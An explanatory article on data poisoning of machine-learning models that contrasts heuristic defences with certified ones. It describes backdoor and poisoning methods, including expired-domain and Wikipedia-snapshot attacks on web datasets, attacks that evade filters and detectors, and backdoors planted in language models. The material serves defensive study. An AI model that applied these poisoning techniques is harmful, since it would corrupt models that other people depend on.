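# Certified robustness against data poisoning: what a formal guarantee promises and where heuristic defences fail

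## Data poisoning and the two kinds of defence

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, removing or altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and the catalogue of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, now also covers image recognition, language processing and tabular data in healthcare and finance.

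Defences against data poisoning are either heuristic or certified. The evidence for a heuristic defence is how well it has performed against the attacks already tried on it. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given result. Judging either kind requires knowing how training data shape a model and who can tamper with the data.

### How a classifier learns

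Much of the research on poisoning concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or tumour and healthy tissue. To build one, developers collect examples and label each one with the correct answer. The model is a formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm works through the examples in batches, usually going over the whole set many times. For each batch, the model predicts a label for every example, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

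A model that detects tumours learns its rule for recognising them from training examples, not from a description someone has written, so a person who controls some of the examples has some control over the rule. Developers test the model on examples they kept out of training, and its accuracy is the share of these it classifies correctly. After deployment, the model receives new inputs without labels.

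An attacker can also leave the training data alone and tamper with the input to a finished model, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing but the classifier gives a different answer. NIST calls this evasion. It leaves the model intact, so the attacker has to alter every input that the model is to get wrong. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the model itself, so the fault affects everyone who uses it afterwards. The distinction matters because researchers also speak of certified robustness against evasion, where the proof covers small changes to a single input but not changes to the training data. A third kind of attacker rewrites the parameters or the training code directly. NIST counts this as poisoning too, under the name "model poisoning", but it is not data poisoning.

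### What attackers want

Some attackers want the model to fail on all kinds of input, as in the spam-filter attack of 2008. The attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam. It then blocked so much genuine mail that it was useless. Such damage is hard to hide because developers already monitor accuracy.

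A targeted attack aims to cause wrong answers on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. For example, a malware author may want a detector to classify one particular file as harmless. The attacker wants the detector to keep catching other people's malware, because a detector that works well attracts no suspicion.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The first published example, BadNets (2017), put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi's thesis at Imperial College London, illustrates the effect with a model that reads a handwritten 5 correctly until a white box appears in the corner of the image,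 and then reads it as a 3. Triggers can also be physical objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings that researchers have used to activate backdoors in face-recognition systems. The attacker has to act twice, once on the training data and again on the input at deployment. In between, the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on ordinary inputs when no attack takes place) can look normal, because the developers' test images do not contain the trigger.

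Poisoning attacks differ in method as well as aim. In label flipping, the attacker mislabels some training examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot control the labels and alters only the examples, often so subtly that each label still looks right to a human checker. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but NIST considers them the more realistic threat because in many settings the attacker can supply data but someone else assigns the labels. In malware detection, the standard example, anyone can submit a file to the platforms where security companies collect samples, and antivirus software then labels it.

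### How poison reaches the training data

The largest datasets come from the open web. Programs called crawlers copy web pages in bulk, and dataset builders select from the copies. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles captioned pictures for training image models, draws on Common Crawl, a free index of crawled pages. LAION's datasets contain more than 5.85 billion entries, which LAION (2023) explained are only links. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to fetch them from the original websites.

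Other data come from users. A chatbot that learns from its conversations takes in whatever people type. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's bot Tay to post abuse, and INSS (2026), the Israeli institute for national security studies, lists Tay among its prominent real-world cases of poisoning. Data can also come from machines. Software that detects attacks on industrial plants is often retrained on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who can feed it false readings during retraining can teach it to treat the pattern of a later attack as normal.

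Developers also reuse datasets that others have assembled, so they inherit any poison the original compiler missed. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, recorded 4,269 downloads of a cleaned portion of LAION's links in one month of 2026.

Outsiders cannot simply add to hospital records or recordings from vehicle fleets, but these data can still be poisoned. A single hospital seldom has enough cases of a rare disease, so it may need to pool its records with others, and a carmaker's recordings come from many vehicles that it does not physically control. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) considers a group of data owners who jointly train a model, such as a cancer-detection tool, on private patient data. Cryptography keeps each owner's records hidden from the rest, but it also prevents anyone from inspecting the pooled records for poison in the usual way. One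 compromised contributor can therefore do harm that the others have trouble tracing.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Researchers long assumed that an attacker could get poisoned examples into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was true of large web datasets and found two ways an attacker could do it.

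Their "split-view" attack exploits the fact that many datasets are lists of links. A user who downloads a picture months or years after the compiler listed it may receive something else. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve new content at the old addresses. In 2022 and 2023 the researchers calculated that, for 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures, or the same share of COYO-700M, another image collection. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that were for sale for less than 1,000 dollars in total, because the compilers had taken nearly a year to gather the links.

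The researchers tested whether anyone would have downloaded poisoned images by buying six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logging the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links that they controlled, and if at least half of that address's requests to their domains were for links in that dataset. Even so, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

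Random errors in 0.01% of a dataset would be harmless, because large neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise in their labels. Poison is effective in much smaller amounts because the attacker picks examples that all push the model the same way. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. Someone who buys a domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions, which are part of the published list. The researchers therefore looked for images on purchasable domains with captions that already named the class they wanted, and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting model misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. The same number of replacements made an image-safety filter reject a harmless picture as indecent in more than 90% of attempts. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that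 later work on language models produced a backdoor with as few as 250 documents.

The other attack, "frontrunning", does not require the attacker to buy anything. Developers who train on Wikipedia use official snapshots, which the site produced twice a month by going through its articles in a fixed order. The researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert false text shortly before that moment. Even if editors soon removed the text from the site, it would remain in the snapshot. Allowing for timing errors and how quickly editors reverse vandalism, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves. They did not expect anyone to reach these rates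 in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals.

So the study showed that an attacker could gain the access needed to poison public datasets, but the researchers poisoned none and measured the effect only on models in their own laboratory. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no sign that anyone had used the method. The closest match was a domain speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

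These findings describe the datasets in 2022 and 2023, and some of the gaps have since closed. The researchers told the maintainers before publication and recommended cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string. If the dataset lists each picture's hash, the downloading program can compute the hash of the file it receives and discard any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets, four of them LAION's, now publish hashes, and the most widely used downloading program, img2dataset, has an option to check them. LAION (2024) confirms that it computed hashes for its five-billion-link collection in early 2023 in response to the study. Separately, it withdrew that collection in December 2023 because it contained links to suspected child-abuse images, and reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. In May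 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners released guidance on AI data security that deals with both attacks and, according to Periop Leader's (2025) summary, advises users to verify the hashes of raw data.

However, a strict hash check also rejects harmless pictures, because websites often resize and re-encode them for innocent reasons, and a mismatched hash doesn't distinguish such a change from an attack. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original hash, so a strict check would discard well over half of the surviving pictures. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the study, were released without hashes. A matching hash also proves only that a picture is the one the compiler saw, so poison that was already on the page when the compiler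 added the link passes the check.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed saving the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include moderators' corrections. Either would make frontrunning harder. They had no comparable remedy for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with and no editor to review changes.

### Heuristic and certified defences

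If some poison may get through, the remaining protection has to come from how developers clean the data, train the model or use its output. A heuristic defence is justified by its record against the attacks it was tested on. It usually starts from an assumption about what poison looks like, for instance that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones, and removes the examples that match or reduces their influence. A shop assistant who checks banknotes with a detector pen relies on this kind of defence. The pen reacts to ordinary paper, which many forgers use, and the shop trusts it because it has caught forgeries before. NIST observes that developers adopted many of the protections now in use against attacks on AI because they appear to work.

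A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can cause a stated change. The threat model sets out what the attacker may alter and how much of it. As an analogy, suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 551 votes to 449. If someone secretly switches 50 ballots from A to B, A still wins by 501 to 499. The returning officer can be sure of A's win without knowing which ballots a cheat would pick, what method they would use, or whether anyone cheated, provided that at most 50 ballots were altered, since altering 51 could produce a tie.

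## How heuristic defences work and why they fail

Developers can apply a heuristic defence to the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from leading security and AI conferences. Almost 60% of the papers proposed ways to inspect or repair a model after training, and 33% proposed changes to the training itself. Fewer than 5% proposed cleaning the data beforehand or combining several stages.

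Each defence relies on a particular difference between poisoned and clean data, or between a poisoned and a clean model. If an attacker can remove that difference, the defence stops working.

### Filtering the training data

A filter scores every training example by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring ones, perhaps 5% of each class. The reasoning is that poison resembling the clean data would barely change the model, so an attacker has to use examples that stand out. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this reasoning on five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

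| Filter | Examples it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average example of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured only along the line joining the averages of the two classes |
| Loss | Those that a provisional model, trained on all the data, fits badly |
| SVD | Those that depart from the few main patterns of variation in the data |
| k-NN | Those whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

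The models were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input, such as the number of times a word appears in an email, by a weight and use the sum to choose between two classes. The researchers added poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean training set. With the filters in place, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of emails used in spam research, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, where the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. None of the older attacks they tried had got past the same filters, because their designers had seldom taken defences into account.

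The filters failed partly because the defender had no separate clean dataset and had to estimate what normal examples look like from the training set, which already contained the poison. The k-NN filter treats an example as normal if it has close neighbours, but those neighbours may be poisoned too. Filters based on class averages are harder to corrupt this way, since 3% of the data cannot move an average very far. But they accept everything within a certain distance of the average, so an attacker who knows the rule can search for the most harmful examples that satisfy it.

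Poison can also be harmful without looking unusual. Anomaly detectors suit faults that arise independently, such as sensor noise. Poisoned examples do harm through their combined effect, so each can look ordinary by itself. Discarding the examples that the trained model fits badly may leave the poison in place, because a successfully poisoned model has learned to fit it.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would have all of this, but the researchers argued that a defence should hold even against those who do. The filters were fully automatic, and a person reading the poisoned examples might have found some of them odd. The experiments also used two-class linear models, which are much simpler than the neural networks in common use today.

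Even so, studies have found the same weakness in other kinds of model. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examines three established defences for models that predict a quantity instead of a class: TRIM and SEVER, which discard suspicious points, and Huber regression, which reduces the influence of points that fit badly. All three protected poorly against attacks that gave up some of their force to be harder to detect. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for malware detectors. The poisoned files were valid programs that resembled normal training data in the features the detectors used. Filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class gave only limited protection, and none of the defences tested reliably stopped the attack.

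*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text has no visible connection with the trait. The poison survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which a different model paraphrased every example. According to the researchers, even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison cannot filter it out. They recommend examining the model's internal workings and auditing it after training.

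### Altering the training procedure

Some defences leave the poison in the data and try to stop the model from learning it. Developers may randomly distort the training images so that an attacker's carefully prepared details have less effect, or limit how much any one example can adjust the model. Later sections cover versions of these methods with proofs, but many versions are supported only by test results.

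Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, introduced EPIC, a method that drops examples during training. It uses each example's gradient, the direction in which the training algorithm would adjust the parameters to fit that example better. The researchers studied targeted attacks that slightly alter images but not their labels. In one experiment, only about 8% of 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success on a model trained from scratch. Early in training, the gradients of these images diverged from those of other images in their class and from one another. EPIC therefore groups the examples of each class by gradient and drops any that end up in a group alone. In tests, it made several leading attacks ineffective, reduced accuracy slightly, and ran 6.9 times faster than the best earlier method.

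EPIC assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to each image and that the harmful images become isolated. The second assumption held for the attacks that Yang and colleagues examined, but it need not hold for future ones. Their paper gives a mathematical guarantee that training on the remaining examples proceeds much as training on the full set would. This guarantee concerns the model's usefulness and does not rule out a successful attack, so EPIC is still a heuristic defence in the sense used here.

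Limiting the influence of individual examples can also backfire. Regularisation penalises large parameter values, which reduces how far any single example can move the model. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation sometimes made their linear classifiers easier to poison. A heavily constrained model is less able to fit a few poisoned points as exceptions to an otherwise sound rule.

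### Inspecting the finished model

A company that downloads a trained model often cannot see the data it was trained on, so it can only examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to address this problem. From 2020, government evaluators planted backdoors in some models in a large collection, and research teams competed to identify them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods the teams arrived at.

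Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the parameters, assuming that a backdoor leaves a trace there. It is fast because it does not run the model on any inputs. It works best on small models when the defender has others to compare them with, and in very large models the trace becomes too faint to find. Trigger inversion is slower but was arguably more successful. It searches for a pattern that, when added to an input, forces the model to give a particular answer. It assumes that the search can reconstruct the trigger and that ordinary models do not contain similar patterns. The second assumption is often false. A model whose training images show cows mostly in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a search for triggers may find this pattern even though nobody planted it.

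The teams developed their detectors using example models from the programme, and many of the detectors were specialised to those examples. Detectors from one round of image tests often did badly on models from other rounds. In a later round on language models, four teams separated poisoned from clean models perfectly, but the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering most detectors lost little accuracy against weaker backdoors. Still, an attacker who can try the trigger many times may accept a backdoor that works only occasionally, which may be harder to detect.

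Other defences inspect inputs as they arrive. One of them, TED, compares an input's internal representation at each layer of the network with those of ordinary inputs from the class the model predicts. It relies on the assumption that an input with a trigger takes a different path through the layers. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included some of TED's developers, showed that adaptive attacks could make the two paths hard to tell apart. The team then strengthened the detector, and the new version achieved more than 90% precision against the adaptive attacks known at the time and some that the team had designed. The evidence for the new detector, like the evidence for the original, is therefore a record of success against a list of attacks, although the list is now longer. Reese and colleagues call this cycle of defence, evasion and repair "cat-and-mouse".

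### Repairing the finished model

If an inspection finds a backdoor, the developer can discard the model or try to repair it. Repair methods retrain the model briefly on a small set of trusted data, remove the artificial neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, or do both. They assume that the model can do without the parts that the backdoor occupies. TrojAI's teams reduced the effect of many backdoors, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

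Researchers usually judge a repair by whether it lowers the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted) while preserving overall accuracy on clean inputs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much these two measures can leave out. They applied six repair methods to image classifiers, giving each method trusted data equal to 5% of the training set. For each method, they selected the model with the highest overall accuracy among those with an attack success rate of at most 10%, so every selected repair had suppressed the backdoor by the usual standards. They then compared the accuracy on each class before and after repair.

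One repair of a traffic-sign classifier reduced the attack success rate to 0.85% and raised overall accuracy by 0.69 percentage points, but accuracy on one class of sign fell by 25 points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, another repair lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the worst-affected class by 52. A loss confined to one class in a hundred hardly changes the average, and gains in other classes can cancel it. The damage was also hard to predict, because different repair methods tended to harm different classes, and the worst-affected class was often not the one the attacker had targeted.

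A low attack success rate after repair may not last either, because a repair can hide a backdoor from the test without removing it. Song and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who found that backdoors returned quickly after an apparently successful repair, and Zhu and colleagues, who found that suppressed backdoors could be reactivated.

### How researchers test defences

A heuristic defence's record is worth more if the tests were demanding. The most informative test is against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. About 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered such an attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The five most common attacks in the papers all dated from 2021 or earlier.

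Most of the defences were tested on easy datasets. Over 73% were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The review's introduction gives this as the share that used either dataset, but its conclusion gives it as the share that used nothing else, so it is unclear which the figure measures. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is closer to what a deployed system handles.

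Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of published defences themselves (15 or 16; the paper gives both numbers), in more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the data before training, performed well on ImageNet-1K. It kept the attack success rate at or below 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, or did not finish. Metasift's success did not carry over to the smaller CIFAR-100, where the average clean accuracy of its models was below 13% even when the data contained no poison.

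When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate also varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, so a single good run reported in a paper may be due to luck.

In these experiments, the researchers ran each defence with its default settings, and they accept that tuning would probably have improved some of the results. But they also used five fixed attacks, none tailored to the defence under test, so an adaptive attacker might have done better. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) examines attacks on language models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task. Many defences have faced only attacks that choose which examples to poison at random or by a simple rule. Choosing the examples more carefully made the attacks stronger, and the authors conclude that the usual tests can drastically underestimate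 how vulnerable a model is.

### Tests with a fully informed attacker

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested defences for federated learning against the best-informed attacker they could devise. In federated learning, each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. The attacker controlled some of the clients, knew exactly how the server combined the updates, and saw every honest client's update before sending its own.

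The researchers designed attacks on 13 defences and tested seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients at which they considered each defence broken.

| Defence | What the server does | Malicious clients needed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages the updates | 1 | 99.6% |
| Norm bounding | Caps the size of each update | 1 | 90.5% |
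| Krum | Keeps the update closest to the others | 1 | 97.3% |
| Clipped super-fine-tuning | Retrains the combined model on a little clean data | 1 | 87.5% |
| Median-of-means | Averages updates in random groups and takes the median | 2 | 99.8% |
| Robust median-of-means | Repeats the grouping ten times and averages the results | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | Removes outliers, caps the rest and adds noise | 2 | 55.6% |
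| Multi-Metrics | Ranks updates by several measures of distance and keeps the best 30% | 4 | 98.9% |

One or two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break six of the seven defences, although FLAME still stopped nearly half of the attempts at that point. With eight malicious clients, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time against all seven. Clean accuracy stayed between 76% and 88% throughout the table, compared with 83% with no defence, so it did not fall enough to reveal the attack.

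This attacker has more power than someone who can only poison data. Malicious clients can send any update, including one that no training set would produce, and real attackers rarely see everyone else's updates in advance. The results show how much these defences relied on the attacker's ignorance, but they do not show that poisoned records at one hospital, for example, would defeat the defences so easily.

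Median-of-means also has a proof, which bounds how far any one update can shift the combined result. The attack stayed within that bound. The attacker shifted each parameter only slightly, but a neural network has millions of parameters, and the small shifts added up to a working backdoor, which the proof did not rule out.

Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by how far the malicious update deviates from the honest ones. Outlier detection and caps work best against large deviations, while retraining on clean data works best against small ones. A defence of a single type therefore leaves a range of deviations that an attacker can use. They combined the two types, and their three best combinations held out in every test, including tests against the fully informed attacker. They offer only a conjecture about whether a combination can close the gap completely, so the evidence for these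 defences is still limited to the attacks that have failed against them so far.

### Lower bounds from tests, upper bounds from proofs

The limits of testing follow from what a test measures. Suppose a threat model permits a certain set of attacks, and let D(a) stand for the damage that attack a causes, such as the error rate of the resulting model. A defender wants to know the worst possible damage, W, which is the largest value of D(a) over all permitted attacks. Researchers can try only some of these attacks. Call the worst damage they find L. Since every attack they tried was a permitted one, W must be at least as large as L, but it may be much larger. A certificate approaches W from the other side. It supplies a number U together with a proof that no permitted attack causes more damage than U. The three quantities are therefore related as follows:

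L ≤ W ≤ U

Testing every attack is seldom possible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and an attacker who may change the labels of 100 of them can choose which 100 in more than 10^311 ways, even before choosing the new labels. Adaptive attacks search this space better than fixed ones and usually bring L closer to W, but they cannot show that the search has found the worst case.

Before 2018, the attacks that Koh and colleagues collected had achieved little against the five filters. Afterwards, the known error rate on Enron was 24%. The filters had not become weaker, so W was the same and only L had changed. The 24% is itself a lower bound, because finding the most harmful poison exactly is computationally intractable. Koh and colleagues relied on approximations, and a better method might do more damage. An upper bound needs a different kind of argument, such as the one Steinhardt and colleagues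 had given in 2017 for some filters of this type, which the next section explains.

A single successful attack can therefore prove a defence inadequate, but failed attacks cannot prove it adequate, however many are tried. A certificate with a high U is also inconclusive, because the defence may be weak, or it may be strong and the proof too crude to show it.

Failed attacks are still evidence that a defence is secure, and other fields rely on such evidence. Nobody has proved that AES, the standard cipher for protecting data, is unbreakable, but banks trust it because cryptographers have publicly attacked it for a quarter of a century without finding a practical way to break it. Defences against poisoning have had far less scrutiny. Abad and colleagues found that about 42% of the papers on backdoor defences did not consider an attacker who knew the defence.

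### The case for heuristic defences

Heuristic defences are nonetheless often the only ones a developer can use. Filtering a dataset or dropping examples during a single training run takes much less computation than training a large number of models to obtain a proof. A developer who has downloaded a finished model cannot apply a certificate that depends on how the model was trained, but can still search it for triggers. Some heuristics are slow, however. Three of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested failed to finish within ten hours in some experiments, and only about 5% of the papers they reviewed reported running times. TrojAI's evaluators regard detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, so a heuristic that can run on a large model may still miss a backdoor.

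Simple defences also stop simple attacks. All the older attacks in the 2018 study failed against ordinary filters, and many attackers will lack the skill or information to design something better. A defence that forces attackers to do more work may deter some, though the extra work can be modest. *Pick Your Poison* puts the computing time for optimising its attack at about 76 hours on a graphics processor for one small benchmark, which a determined attacker could manage.

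Many of these defences are useful even when there is no attacker. Large datasets contain wrong labels, corrupted files and false statements, and filtering them out improves the model. A filter that screens medical text, for example, can remove errors whether or not someone planted them. Searching a finished model for triggers can also expose accidental shortcuts, such as the link between cows and grass, which Reese and colleagues consider a safety problem in their own right.

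Heuristics can also give some protection against attacks that a certificate does not cover. A certificate for 50 poisoned examples guarantees nothing against 500, but a filter might remove most of the 500. Certificates against data poisoning also do not cover an attacker who changes the model's parameters directly, whereas a detector that examines the finished model may find a backdoor however it was inserted. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, from checks on where data and models come from to monitoring after deployment. They also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

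Developers can also put a filter in front of a certified defence, but this can invalidate the certificate. A certificate typically covers attacks that change up to a fixed number of training examples. If the filter scores each example by comparing it with the rest of the dataset, a single poisoned example can alter which clean examples the filter removes. The data that reach the certified defence may then differ by more examples than the attacker changed, and the proof may no longer hold for attacks within the original limit. A filter that applies a fixed rule to each example separately avoids this problem, because poisoning one example cannot affect whether the filter removes another.

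## What a certificate states and what it leaves out

A certificate against data poisoning compares the model a developer has trained with all the models that the same procedure would have produced from slightly different data. Let D be a training set, x an input, and f(D, x) the class that a model trained on D gives to x. Let d(D, D') be the number of changes it takes to turn D into another training set D', and let r be the poisoning budget, the largest number of changes the attacker can make. A certificate for the prediction on x is a proof of this statement:

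f(D', x) = f(D, x) for every D' with d(D, D') ≤ r

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) defines the certified radius as the largest r for which the guarantee holds. If a model classifies a photograph as a stop sign with a certified radius of 20, no set of 20 changes to the training data would have produced a different classification. Each photograph has its own radius, and for some it is zero.

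The symbol f covers everything between the data and the answer, including the type of model, the training algorithm and its settings. The formula only makes sense if the same data always lead to the same answer. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition because it shuffles the examples and starts from random parameters. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which takes a vote among many models, therefore sorts the examples before training and fixes the random seed. Other methods keep the randomness and certify the answer that randomly trained models give most often. For a model that writes text, the developer also has to decide which outputs count as the same answer.

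The word "every" makes this a worst-case guarantee. It covers the most damaging dataset within the budget, even if nobody knows how to find it. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the method and its settings, and chooses different changes for each input, because the proof already covers any dataset that results. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) assume such a well-informed attacker because security engineers consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy, and because a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. The proof covers all these datasets at once by using some property of the training procedure that limits what any r changes can do.

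### What counts as a change

What a poisoning budget covers depends on how changes are counted. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions. Altering an example, even just its label, counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one. So a certified radius of 20 covers 20 added examples, 20 missing ones, ten altered ones, or any mixture that adds up to 20.

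A narrower rule lets the attacker change only labels and counts each flipped label once. Certificates under this rule tend to be larger. On a German set of 39,209 traffic-sign images, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against 20 insertions or deletions. That covers only ten label flips, because each flip counts as a deletion and an insertion. A variant of their method designed for label flips certified at least half against 176 flips. The variant does better because it can learn from all the images without their labels, assuming the attacker has not touched the images. If the attacker can upload images, the certificate for 176 flips no longer holds.

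When attackers make small changes to the examples, the budget can measure the size of the changes instead of their number. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) adds up the changes to all the images in the dataset and limits the total. The limit can be very small. Levine and Feizi point out that, for a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest certificate Weber and colleagues reported with an earlier method of this type covered a distortion of two pixels across the whole set.

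Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the attacker with four separate limits.

| Symbol | What it limits |
|---|---|
| m_p | The number of training examples the attacker alters |
| ε_f | How far the features of each altered example may move |
| ε_l | How far the label of each altered example may move |
| ε_te | How far the input may move at deployment |

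Many older threat models are special cases of this framework. Setting ε_f and ε_te to zero leaves an attacker who can only change labels. Setting ε_l to zero gives a clean-label attacker, and a positive ε_te allows a backdoor trigger. The attacker can only replace examples and cannot add or remove them. Ten altered examples count as 10 here but as 20 under Levine and Feizi's rule, so anyone comparing certificates from the two papers has to convert the counts.

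With four limits, a single radius can't describe what the defence withstands. Rose and Oprea instead compute a region containing every combination of the four limits for which the prediction holds. Tightening one limit can allow another to be loosened. On MNIST, they could certify against considerably more altered images when each image moved by a distance of at most 1 than when the attacker could change it freely. At a distance of 2, this advantage almost disappeared. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning a single pixel from black to white.

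A limit on how far each example can move can be converted into a limit on the whole dataset. If an attacker moves m examples by at most ε each, the Euclidean distance between the old and new datasets is at most ε√m. For 100 images that each move by at most 1, the total distance is at most 10. A certificate for a total distance of 10 would cover this attacker, but it would also have to cover one who moves a single image by 10, so it is harder to obtain than a certificate that limits both the number of images changed and the distance each one moves.

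### What a certificate means for a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, the input changes as well as the training data. One kind of certificate, in which ε_te is positive, guarantees that the poisoned model's answer on the input with the trigger matches the clean model's answer on the input without it, provided the trigger is small enough. Rose and Oprea used a limit of 1 on the trigger's size in their backdoor experiments on MNIST. A white box of three pixels by three on a black corner moves the image by a distance of 3, so it would be outside that threat model.

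A certificate that limits only the training data can cover a trigger of any size. The developer computes it for the input with the trigger in place, so it guarantees only that a model trained on clean data would have given the same answer to that input. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, this protects against backdoors only if the trigger does not work without poisoned training data. A small white box probably would not make a clean model misread a 5, but a sticker that covers most of a road sign might make it misread the sign. The certificate would then hold even though the answer was wrong.

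### When the data may already be poisoned

The definition starts from a dataset D and considers what an attacker could do to it. But a developer usually starts with data that may already be poisoned and has no clean copy to compare them with. The certificate is still useful because the number of changes needed to turn one dataset into another is the same in both directions.

Call the data the developer received D_rec, and call the data that would have arrived without an attacker D_clean. The developer trains on D_rec and computes a certificate with radius r, which covers every dataset within r changes of D_rec. If the attacker made at most r changes, D_clean is one of those datasets. It follows that

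f(D_rec, x) = f(D_clean, x)

The model therefore answers as it would have if nobody had interfered. The developer does not have to find the poisoned examples or know whether there are any. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) makes the same point about its theorems. They show how large an attack would have to be to change the answer, whether it is a future attack on clean data or a past attack on data that may already be poisoned.

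The argument requires a proof that also covers changing the received data back into the clean data. If the attacker only inserted examples, this means deleting them. A proof that covers only insertions is valid for a developer who starts with clean data, but it would not help one who may have received poisoned data. Levine and Feizi's rule covers both insertions and deletions.

A certificate of this kind cannot be used to detect whether an attack took place. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 examples, and the resulting model gives a wrong answer with a certified radius of 300. The certificate is true because no set of up to 300 changes to the received data would alter the answer, but it does not apply to D_clean, which is 5,000 changes away. The radius can be large because the clean data strongly support the answer or because the poison does. The developer needs some other reason to believe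 that the attacker made at most 300 changes.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Even within the budget, the certificate guarantees only that poisoning did not change the answer. If a model trained on clean data would have mistaken a tumour for healthy tissue, the certified model makes the same mistake. A wrong answer can have as large a certificate as a right one.

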